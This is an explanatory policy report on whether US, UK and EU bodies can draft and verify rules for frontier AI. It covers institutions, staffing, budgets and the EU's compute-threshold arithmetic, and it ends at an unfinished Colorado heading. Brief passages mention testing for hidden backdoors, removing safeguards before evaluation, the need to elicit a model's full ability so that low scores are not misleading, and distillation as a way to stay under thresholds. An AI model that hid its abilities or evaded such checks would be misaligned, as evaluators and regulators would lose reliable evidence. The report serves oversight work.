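# Can governments write and verify rules for frontier AI?

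## What must a government be able to do to write and check a frontier AI rule?

Frontier AI regulation covers the laws, official guidance and voluntary agreements that apply to the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and to the systems companies build on them. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets extra duties for the makers of the most powerful models. The US federal government and the United Kingdom rely mainly on voluntary testing arrangements with AI companies.

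Writing a frontier AI rule takes lawyers who can turn a policy aim into text that a court will apply, and engineers who understand the models well enough to know what the text should require. Most of those engineers work for the companies that the rule would bind. IFP, a US think tank that argues for a larger federal testing budget, describes a wide information gap in which competition keeps much knowledge about frontier models secret, and what becomes public tends to circulate among experts rather than officials.

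### Three institutions

The US body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It took its present name in autumn 2026, after a presidential order adopted "super intelligence" as the term for AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its mandate, described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of national-security risks and help with voluntary standards, but it has no power to compel a company.

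The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release and advises ministers and allied governments, but it has no regulatory powers. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it to reflect a focus on dangers such as chemical weapons and cyber-attacks (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

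The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Its staff prepare guidelines and codes, and they also investigate possible breaches, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a research note for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) points out that only the Office enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

### The kinds of legal text

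Legislatures usually state an AI developer's duties in general terms, and other people fill in the details in documents that are quicker to change than a statute.

| Text | Who usually drafts it | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Professional drafters: the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel in the UK, the Offices of the Legislative Counsel in the US Congress. In the EU, Commission officials write a proposal, which Parliament and Council amend | Binding; slow to change | The AI Act |
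| Regulation | Lawyers and policy staff in a ministry or agency, using a power that a statute gives them | Binding within the limits of that power | The Commission's July 2026 rules on how it tests models |
| Guidance | Officials of the enforcing body | Explains how that body reads the law; a court may disagree | The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models |
| Code of practice | In the EU, the AI Office with developers, scientists and other experts | Voluntary, but a recognised way to show compliance | The EU's 2025 Code of Practice |
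| Technical standard | Committees of standards bodies, with many members from companies | Voluntary unless a law attaches an effect to it | A European harmonised standard |
| Treaty annex | Diplomats with government scientists | Binding on the states that join | The Verification Annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention |

The word "regulation" means different things in EU law and in American and British law. The AI Act is formally an EU Regulation, a law that applies directly in every member state, so it belongs in the table's top row. The EU equivalents of what American and British lawyers call regulations are mostly delegated and implementing acts.

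Some influential documents don't fit in any row of the table. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI most of its current tasks, but IFP describes the plan as a "should" and not a "shall", because it recommends actions to agencies without requiring them. NIST's guidelines are also voluntary, and *Artificial intelligence*, published by NIST, describes the international standards the agency supports as "voluntary and market-driven".

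### From duty to consequence

A frontier AI rule might require a developer to assess and reduce severe risks from its model. To make that rule work, a government has to (1) define whom it covers, (2) state the duty, (3) specify what satisfies the duty, (4) obtain evidence, (5) judge the evidence and (6) impose a consequence. EU law now has text for all six steps, so it serves as the example.

At step 1, the EU relies mainly on a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI Act places heavier duties on models with "systemic risk", which in most cases means models with "high-impact capabilities". Under the classification rule in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has those capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single piece of arithmetic,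 such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need almost 800 years to reach 10^25, and ten thousand of them would need about a month.

Engineers estimate the amount of arithmetic needed to train a standard language model by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens comes to 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is just over the threshold, but half the data would put it below. An engineer therefore has to know which training runs count towards the total, and that some designs need far less arithmetic than their size suggests because they use only a fraction of their parameters on each token.

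Compute is also only a proxy for danger, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for the threshold to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, with advice from scientists, industry and others. The Commission can also designate a model using other criteria in the Act, including its parameter count, the quality or size of its data, and the kinds of input and output it handles.

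For step 1, the lawyer needs to know what a presumption does and who may change the number without a new statute. The presumption leaves the developer to argue that its model is less capable than the number implies, and the Commission may change the number by delegated act. The 2025 guidelines also use a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as one test of whether something is a general-purpose model, but the classification of a model on either side of that figure may still depend on whether it has "significant generality". *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the guidelines do not define this term.

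OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes capability thresholds based on perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Anyone drafting such a threshold would have to specify the test text and how it is split into tokens, because the score depends on both.

Step 2 is to define the duty. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with standardised protocols "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

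An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, for instance whether it can break into a practice computer network unaided. The standardised protocols that Article 55 refers to barely exist for some risks. IFP describes building tests for hidden backdoors and for resistance to attack as an open research problem.

A lawyer would also notice that the duty extends to risks from a model's "development", while the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. Whether the duty covers a powerful model that only the company's own staff use depends on how those two passages are read together. The European Commission's *General FAQ* settles part of the question by including models used for internal processes that are essential to a service for third parties.

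The word "mitigate" does not specify how much a developer must do, so step 3 has to settle that. Article 55 gives providers three ways to show compliance. They may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard appears; follow the standard, which creates a presumption of compliance for the obligations it covers; or propose other adequate means for the Commission to assess. The lawyer has to distinguish the legal effects of these routes, and the engineer has to specify the tests, the number of attempts, and the result that calls for stronger safeguards. Without these details, an evaluator at step 5 will have a score but no threshold to compare it with.

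Steps 4 and 5 make up verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a company (or, under a treaty, a state) is following a rule. Documents are the easiest evidence to obtain, but they are the company's own account. Testing the model gives a more independent check, and how much testers learn depends on their access. Testers see only outputs if they use an API, an interface that lets outside software send a model requests and receive its answers. If they have the weights, the parameter values that training produces, they can look inside the model or retrain it to reveal abilities that its safeguards were suppressing. Developers can also reduce or remove the safeguards before testing, so that a refusal doesn't hide a dangerous ability. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, on voluntary deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and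 xAI, reports that developers frequently do this.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) puts this knowledge into legal text. The Commission may ask for source code, weights, the hosting infrastructure, or the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. It may set minimum latency and throughput, which matters because a slow connection can ruin a test that needs thousands of runs. It may also require the company to switch off logging, since logs could show the company what the examiner was looking for. A drafter with no technical help would probably have written only "access to the model". The legal half of step 4 is just as necessary. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires a request for access to state its legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and the possible fines, and omitting any of these gives the company an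 argument against the request.

Evaluators can't judge the evidence at step 5 from a score alone. A model's performance depends on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, so evaluators have to experiment to find its highest ability. IFP adds that they must read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. A low score is good evidence of safety only if competent evaluators tried hard to get the model to score well.

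At this step, the lawyer worries about whether the finding will hold up in court. A court can reject a finding based on a sound test if the company had no fair chance to contest it. Under the July 2026 regulation, the Commission has to examine an outside expert's ownership ties and any contracts the expert had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider then gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings.

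Step 6 consists of fines and orders to fix or withdraw a model. In the EU, fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The lawyer must know which of these measures the statute permits and in what sequence, while the engineer must know whether an order would have any effect. A company can stop serving a model through its API within hours, but nobody can recall weights that the public has already downloaded.

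The US federal government has only the middle part of this chain. CAISI obtains evidence by agreement and judges it, but federal law imposes no duty of this kind before the test and no penalty based on the result.

### Expertise, authority and influence

A government's capacity to deal with AI has three parts, and a government body can have any of them without the others. Expertise is the ability to understand and test the models. Authority is the legal power to make demands and punish refusal. Influence is the ability to get decision-makers to act on what the experts find.

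Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written before the autumn renaming, describes a centre with some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI. But nobody in the federal government or at the companies was legally obliged to listen to them. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, the centre appears to have tested the model only days earlier. But the decision came out of a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders, and the test results seem to have had little influence on it.

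UK AISI has no more authority than its American counterpart, CAISI, but Transformer reports that it is listened to more. Its work feeds into regulatory regimes, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, in their published safety documents for recent models, credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because companies choose what these documents include, and NIST's agreements allow for testing in classified settings. By contrast, the AI Office has firm authority, but Christoph considers its unit for systemic-risk models small for its task.

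Moving experts closer to power may increase their influence but somewhat weaken their expertise. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, The Information reported in October 2026 that three senior CAISSI officials were due to move to the White House, and a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The following month, two former officials told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers expect the arrangement to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that findings the industry dislikes will be softened or buried, which outsiders would struggle to detect because the centre has stopped publishing its research.

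## How many qualified people do governments have?

The American, British and European bodies that oversee frontier AI have fewer than 500 staff in total, based on a rough count that combines figures from different dates. Probably no more than about 200 of them do technical work on advanced models.

| Body | Date | Staff | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Fiscal 2026, to 30 September 2026 | No separate count in NIST's budget | $10 million from Congress; about $15 million with a loan |
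| CAISSI (US) | November 2026 | As above | $10 million |
| UK AISI | December 2024 | Over 150 | No figure for this date |
| UK AISI | August 2025 | About 250, of whom about 90 technical | Roughly $80–90 million, inferred from 2026 comparisons |
| EU AI Office | December 2024 | About 85, of whom about 30 on the AI Act | Part of the Commission's budget |
| EU AI Office | Spring 2026 | Over 140, of whom over 40 in the AI safety unit | As above |
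| EU AI Office | July–August 2026 | About 145, of whom 36 or 37 in the AI safety unit | As above |
| EU AI Office | Late September 2026 | About 40 in the AI safety unit | As above |

### The American and British institutes

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The statement accompanying the law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provided at least $55 million for NIST's AI research but only "up to" $10 million for CAISI.

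The centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to federal agencies' technology. IFP counts the loan as $5 million a year over fiscal 2025 and 2026, bringing the centre's annual total to $15 million. Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September, so unless the Commerce Department has replaced the loan, the centre's annual funding has fallen by a third, to $10 million.

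Press reports differ on how far the US lags behind Britain because they start from different American figures. In July 2026 Transformer put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISSI's, using the $15 million baseline. In November the Associated Press, in the report carried by ABC News, put CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, using $10 million. The two ratios imply similar British budgets, just under $90 million and about $80 million. The gap is much wider relative to the size of each government's budget. IFP calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year on AI testing to match the UK's share.

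CAISSI's headcount is harder to establish. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 posts for all of the agency's AI work in fiscal 2026, with no separate figure for CAISSI. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISSI's staff. If UK AISI still had about 250 people, CAISSI had at most about 80. The number may be far lower, since 80 would be most of NIST's AI posts.

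### The EU AI Office

In December 2024 the AI Office had about 85 staff, only about 30 of whom worked on implementing the AI Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, was arguing for a much larger office. By spring 2026 the total had passed 140, according to a reply to a parliamentary question by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). She said more than 40 people worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

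The total of 140 overstates how many people supervise frontier models, because the Office also handles matters such as international coordination and the use of AI for social good. Two units do most of the supervision. One covers regulation and compliance, and the other, the AI safety unit, checks how the makers of the most advanced models manage severe risks. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two units at about the time the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

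Two other counts of the safety unit from that same week were slightly lower than Virkkunen's. Stan (2026) counted 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, an article on the Croatian news site tportal that relays Politico's reporting, gives 37. A few people may have left since the spring, or the counts may treat temporary staff differently. According to tportal, the unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, a period that includes all of the Commission's preparation of the Code of Practice. The head appointed in January 2026 has a doctorate in neuroscience and a career in telecoms policy and EU funding.

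AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported on 31 July that the Commission was expanding the Office by 38 people. Adding them to the 2026 headcount would be a mistake, because this is probably the same recruitment round that Politis describes. Politis reports that the Commission had advertised contract posts in the two units and expected about 40 of them to become available during 2027. A New York Times investigation, summarised in Uuk's (2026) *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, still found only about 40 people in the safety unit in late September.

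The Commission can also call on outsiders. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a new lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. The panel first met shortly before enforcement began. Its members can advise and carry out evaluations, but Commission staff still have to open cases, write requests and defend decisions.

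The Office now also enforces the rules for AI systems that come from the same provider as their underlying model, and for systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Christoph warned in May that these extra duties would worsen its staff shortage.

### China

No comparable count exists for China. Its nearest equivalent to the Western institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, which links existing universities, laboratories and state research institutes. The association does not publish how many staff it has of its own. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which enforces the country's rules on generative AI services, does not publish how many of its officials can test a frontier model. The public record does not show whether China has more or fewer qualified people than the EU.

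### What would be enough?

Several people and organisations have estimated how many staff a government needs. IFP shows its working, so a reader can take its estimate apart. It started from the jobs that the AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary had given CAISSI, and sorted them into four workstreams:

- bringing frontier AI expertise into government, at $3.5 million a year
- developing evaluations and standards, at $24.6 million
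- monitoring the field and running evaluations, at $13.7 million
- distributing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry, at $10.2 million

These come to $52 million. IFP estimated that one employee costs about $350,000 by taking the top salary on the general federal pay scale in Washington, $195,200 in 2025, and multiplying it by 1.8 to cover benefits and NIST's internal running costs. At that rate, $52 million would pay for roughly 149 people.

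IFP then added costs that do not belong to any one workstream. It allowed one member of support staff for every six to ten technical staff, and added 10 percent to personnel costs for other overheads. It then added 10 percent of that larger sum for contracts and grants, and 8 percent of it for computing power. Total spending is therefore about 1.3 times the cost of personnel (1.1 × 1.18). IFP's final figure of $84 million implies about $65 million for personnel, which pays for about 185 people.

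That leaves about 36 people for leadership and support, more than the stated ratio of one support post for every six technical ones allows. At that ratio, the total would be about $79 million. IFP describes its figure as "up to" $84 million, so the mismatch is not serious, but even on its own assumptions the estimate is accurate only to within perhaps 10 percent.

The flat salary is a bigger source of uncertainty. IFP acknowledges that it overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior technical staff. NIST's own plans provide a check. For fiscal 2027, NIST requested $16 million for 34 new posts at CAISI, or about $472,000 a post including equipment, contracts and all other expenses. IFP's method gives about $454,000. The figures are close even though NIST assumes much lower pay, averaging about $146,000 across the 34 posts, and spends more on other things.

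Dividing each proposed budget by IFP's $454,000 shows roughly how many people it would support.

| Proposal | Annual budget | Staff at IFP's rates | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's current appropriation | $10 million | 22 | Unchanged since fiscal 2024 |
| H.R. 9363, a House bill | $20 million | 44 | A ceiling set by House appropriators |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | 59 | Existing base of $11 million, plus 34 posts and more testing |
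| IFP's "equipped" centre | $84 million | 185 | Every AI readiness task in the AI Action Plan |
| Rep. Jay Obernolte's figure | About $100 million | 220 | His judgement of what an expanded role would need |

The first row suggests that CAISSI has far fewer than 80 people, the maximum implied by Transformer's ratio. If it has closer to 80, its staff must cost much less than IFP assumes or be paid from other budgets.

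The President's request is close to IFP's figure of $26 million for a "limited" centre. Such a centre could run core tests on new American and foreign models for dangers such as helping people make weapons or carry out cyber-attacks, but it would have little capacity to work with industry or intelligence agencies. IFP notes that officials prepared the request before the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were much more capable of cyber-attacks than earlier models.

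NIST budgets for a quarter of the new posts to be vacant over the first year, which leaves the equivalent of 25 full-time staff. In return for the funding, it promises to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027, compared with four under the existing budget. The centre currently publishes nothing, so for now that target means little. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a slide deck from NIST's budget office, puts the total request at $28 million. The extra million appears to be an adjustment for inflation.

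The largest American estimate is in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow. It proposes 80 to 150 technical staff, in line with IFP's 149, and a yearly budget of $67–155 million. It adds $155–275 million in set-up costs because it assumes that the government will hold model weights and secret data, such as material on nuclear weapons design, on its own computers. These computers could be modest, with 128 to 512 advanced AI chips, and most of the difficulty lies in securing them against a hostile state. IFP allows under $6 million a year for computing power, which would not pay for such a facility. Whether $84 million is enough therefore depends heavily on whether testers examine the models at the companies or on government computers.

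The think tank Pour Demain recommends that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. According to Christoph, it also found the Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. The AI researcher Théophile Touzet estimates that about 35 people supervise the most powerful models and that the job will probably take more than 150, according to *EU blir världens AI-polis* on the Swedish news site Dagens PS. If the Commission fills all 40 or so new posts in 2027 and nobody leaves, the regulation and safety units will together have about 110 people, 50 fewer than Pour Demain's minimum, with three years to go.

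Voss wanted more than 200 people in the same two units by the end of 2025. He based that number on the 200 staff the Commission had promised for enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. IFP likewise compared its proposed staffing with UK AISI's. These comparisons show the size of a serious effort in a related field or another country, but not whether that effort has enough people. There may also be no natural limit to how many staff would be useful. IFP says research into hidden backdoors and resistance to attack could absorb many more staff before the benefit of adding more fell off, and it kept its proposed numbers low because outside researchers can do much of that work.

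Most of the estimates also come from people who want larger institutions. That is a reason to treat the exact numbers with care, but it doesn't change the general picture much. Even the President's budget request, which proposes cuts to most of NIST's other research, would more than double CAISI's budget.

### Has Congress paid for more?

Congress had not enacted a larger budget for CAISSI by mid-November 2026. The government was running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally holds agencies' funding at the previous year's level. The resolution was due to expire on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). The Senate's bill to fund the Commerce Department, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was only a committee draft, dated 12 November.

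H.R. 9363 would write the centre into law. The House science committee approved it unanimously in late June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill authorises up to $20 million, but the centre would receive the money only if Congress also appropriated it in a separate law.

The $20 million also reflects a budget limit rather than anyone's estimate of what the centre needs. Transformer reports that a House rule prevented the committee from exceeding a limit set by the appropriations committee. Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, told a hearing in July that the centre likely needed closer to $100 million a year. FedScoop reports that he had offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would require. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe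 Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment.

Obernolte's figure matches the amount in the Great American AI Act, a draft bill he wrote with Rep. Lori Trahan. Under that draft, CAISSI would license and oversee the private organisations that audit AI models. The $100 million would therefore pay for a larger job than the one IFP costed at $84 million, so the two figures agree less closely than they appear to.

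A newer proposal, the American AI Security Act, would give much of the testing to the National Security Agency. The bill, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the agency access to certain models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review each model, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so a shortage of reviewers would mean that models reached the public without a completed review.

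The administration could give CAISI more money without waiting for Congress. IFP notes that NIST's leaders have discretion over about 70 percent of a $1.1 billion research account and could move some of it to CAISI. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told the July hearing that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources".

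### Lawyers and legislative drafters

Almost all of the public argument about capacity concerns engineers. NIST's list of the 34 new posts for CAISSI includes AI research scientists, evaluators, cyber-attack specialists and one "AI standards architect", but no lawyers. That makes sense while the centre has no power to make rules, but if Congress gave it duties such as licensing auditors, it would need lawyers to write the licence conditions and defend them in court. The Federation of American Scientists' memo includes legal staff, but groups them with procurement, computing and administration in a category that makes up 15 to 20 percent of the total.

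The EU began hiring lawyers for the AI Office later than engineers. Voss reports that the Office published its first call for legal and policy staff in December 2024, nine months after its call for technology specialists and four months after the AI Act entered into force. Drafting of the Code of Practice was already under way. The regulation and compliance unit has about 35 people, based on subtracting the safety unit from the two-unit total of 71. Not all of them are lawyers, and the Commission doesn't say how many are. The unit can also turn to the Commission's central Legal Service, which advises every department and represents the Commission in court.

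Statutes pass through small central drafting offices. The House and Senate Offices of the Legislative Counsel each employ several dozen attorneys, and the UK's Office of the Parliamentary Counsel has about 50 lawyers. They cover every subject their legislatures make law on, and none of the three offices publishes how many of its lawyers have experience with AI.

A shortage of AI knowledge in these offices matters less than it might seem, because drafters work from instructions. In the UK, lawyers in the responsible ministry send the Parliamentary Counsel a written account of what a bill should achieve. In Congress, the instructions come from members and committee staff. A good drafter will notice when an instruction is ambiguous or conflicts with an existing statute. But a drafter is unlikely to notice when an instruction contains the wrong technical threshold, so the people giving the instructions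 need the technical knowledge.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study technical questions for its committees. By the 1990s the office had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $20 million a year. Its analysts consulted panels of outside experts and set out options for legislation, usually without recommending one. The new Republican majority ended the office's funding in 1995 as part of cuts to Congress's own spending.

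The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that does some of the work the Office of Technology Assessment used to do. Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the office by funding it. Even without adjusting for three decades of inflation, the office's last budgets were about twice what Congress now gives CAISI.

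## What goes wrong in the text when drafters lack expertise?

A legislative drafter who receives a mistaken technical instruction can turn it into clear, enforceable law, and the mistake then binds everyone the law covers. In AI rules, such mistakes mostly take four forms:

- A proxy stops tracking the risk. The law measures something convenient, such as training compute, and the dangerous models stop being the ones with the highest numbers.
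- A definition covers too much or too little, so that it catches spreadsheets or misses a stolen frontier model.
- Nobody can test the duty, because no agreed method shows whether a company has met it.
- A deadline depends on technical work that nobody has finished.

A lack of expertise is only one possible cause of flawed text. Haste, lobbying and political compromise can produce the same wording, and governments rarely publish the instructions they gave their drafters. The best evidence of the cause is usually the timetable, the changes between drafts, and what the people involved said about them.

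### The compute threshold, worked through

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data. The usual approximation gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The factor of six is there because, for each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. The result is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, but about a third of the 10^26 that California and other US drafters have chosen. The same model would therefore be subject to the EU's heaviest duties but fall outside California's frontier AI law.

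The sum is less precise than it looks because it depends on what the developer includes. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and its recitals mention pre-training, synthetic data and fine-tuning without setting out how to count them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill in much of the detail. Their general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

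Reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and the developer trains it on the attempts, rewarding the good ones, is the easiest case to get wrong. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens of attempts and then trains on all of them. Generating the attempts takes 8 × 10^23 operations, and training on them takes another 2.4 × 10^24. A drafter who defined training compute as the arithmetic that updates the parameters would leave out the operations used to generate the attempts. The Commission's general rule appears to include them, although developers need not count the compute used to train a reward model, a separate model that scores the attempts.

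Whether a model exceeds the threshold can depend on synthetic data, meaning text that another model has written. Suppose a company trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. An in-house model with a trillion parameters, itself trained on 20 trillion tokens, wrote 3 trillion tokens for the project, and the company kept the best trillion.

| What the law counts | Total FLOP | EU threshold (10^25) |
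|---|---|---|
| Training the smaller model | 6 × 10^24 | Below |
| The above, plus writing the synthetic tokens that the company kept | 8 × 10^24 | Below |
| The above, plus writing the tokens that it discarded | 1.2 × 10^25 | Above |
| The above, plus training the larger model | 1.3 × 10^26 | Above |

The Commission chose the third row. Discarded text counts because the company had to generate all of it to find the part worth keeping. Compute used to train the larger model doesn't count, even when the developer distils it, which means training the smaller model to imitate it. A company could therefore use more than 10^26 operations to train a model it never releases, distil it into a smaller one, and sell the smaller one without crossing the threshold. The Commission also excludes compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since nobody may be able to tell it apart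 from other public text. If the company in the example published its 3 trillion tokens, its total would drop to 6 × 10^24.

These choices are defensible, but a drafter has to know they exist. Developers may also use any measurement method they believe is accurate to within 30 percent, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith could have used 1.04 × 10^25.

Other companies may also modify a model after its release, and the AI Act does not specify when they take on a provider's duties. The Commission says they do if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats a change as significant if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 floating-point operations, equivalent to training it on another 5 trillion tokens.

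Many modifiers will not know how much compute the original developer used. If they can't estimate it, the Commission has them use the legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the limit then becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the model in the example would stay under the limit if it knew the original figure, but would become a provider if it had to use the threshold. The fallback is strict because most models with systemic risk took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

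A modification can also be dangerous at a tiny fraction of either limit. Training the same model on 100 million tokens, which may be far more than is needed to remove its safeguards, takes about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, or one fifty-thousandth of 1.2 × 10^25. The European Commission's reasoning implies that the original developer should foresee such small changes in its risk assessment. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

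### When compute and capability separate

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, shows how quickly training compute can become a poor proxy for capability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks. OpenAI has not published the numbers, so this is an outside estimate. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training if OpenAI had followed its earlier pattern.

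Epoch AI attributes the change to post-training, which is done after a model has learned from its main body of data. Developers had typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. From about September 2024, new reinforcement learning methods for "reasoning models" made extra post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In the worked example, that would reduce compute from 3.6 × 10^25 to about 3.6 × 10^24 plus a small amount for post-training, putting the model under the EU threshold with no loss of ability. The size of the reduction varies between benchmarks, and Epoch AI had limited data.

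The compute count can fall while the developer's total effort rises, because the Commission's guidelines leave out exploratory research that improves the model only through what the researchers learn from it. OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

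The people who chose 10^25 may still have been well informed. Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary, since post-training would soon use a lot of compute too. Compute also has a practical advantage over test scores because developers plan it in advance, which lets the Commission require notice before training is complete. The AI Act also lets the Commission revise the number. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a draft of California's expert report, recommended regular updates because techniques such as distillation could make a threshold obsolete. A fixed number becomes a drafting failure when nobody has the power or the staff to revise it.

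### Definitions and deadlines in the EU guidelines

During drafting, the Commission raised the lower of its thresholds, which determines whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the working paper sent out for consultation in April 2025 proposed 10^22 FLOP. The final guidelines use 10^23. The Commission explains that several of its reference models came from universities and research non-profits, so they were unrepresentative of the models the law should cover. This technical error made the proposed rule too broad, and a month of consultation, with advice from a pool of outside experts, was enough to catch it.

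The new number still doesn't fully match the Act. One of the Act's recitals suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. But in the Commission's list of examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below 10^23, while one with 600 million exceeds it because its developer used eleven times as much data. The guidelines also need exceptions for models that exceed the number but do only one thing, such as transcribing speech or playing chess.

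The timetable caused other problems. The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025, fifteen days before the duties applied. The official template for summarising training data, which one of those duties required, was still in preparation. The Commission also acknowledged that outside evaluators were still developing their methods and might use inconsistent ones at first, so a developer could commission a serious test and still not know whether it had met its duty. The legislators had partly allowed for delay by ruling out fines until August 2026 and by giving the Commission powers to write common rules itself if the Code of Practice or the harmonised standards (which did run late) were not ready.

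Some of the faults in the text came from haste rather than a lack of engineering expertise. The guidelines repeatedly cite paragraph 115 for the meaning of "training compute", but the explanation is in paragraph 118. They also place the one-third rule in paragraph 60, when it is in paragraph 63. Three bullet points or continuation lines seem to have become numbered paragraphs late in the process, which shifted the later paragraph numbers by three. Another week of drafting might have prevented these errors.

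### Colorado: four weeks to pass, two years to replace

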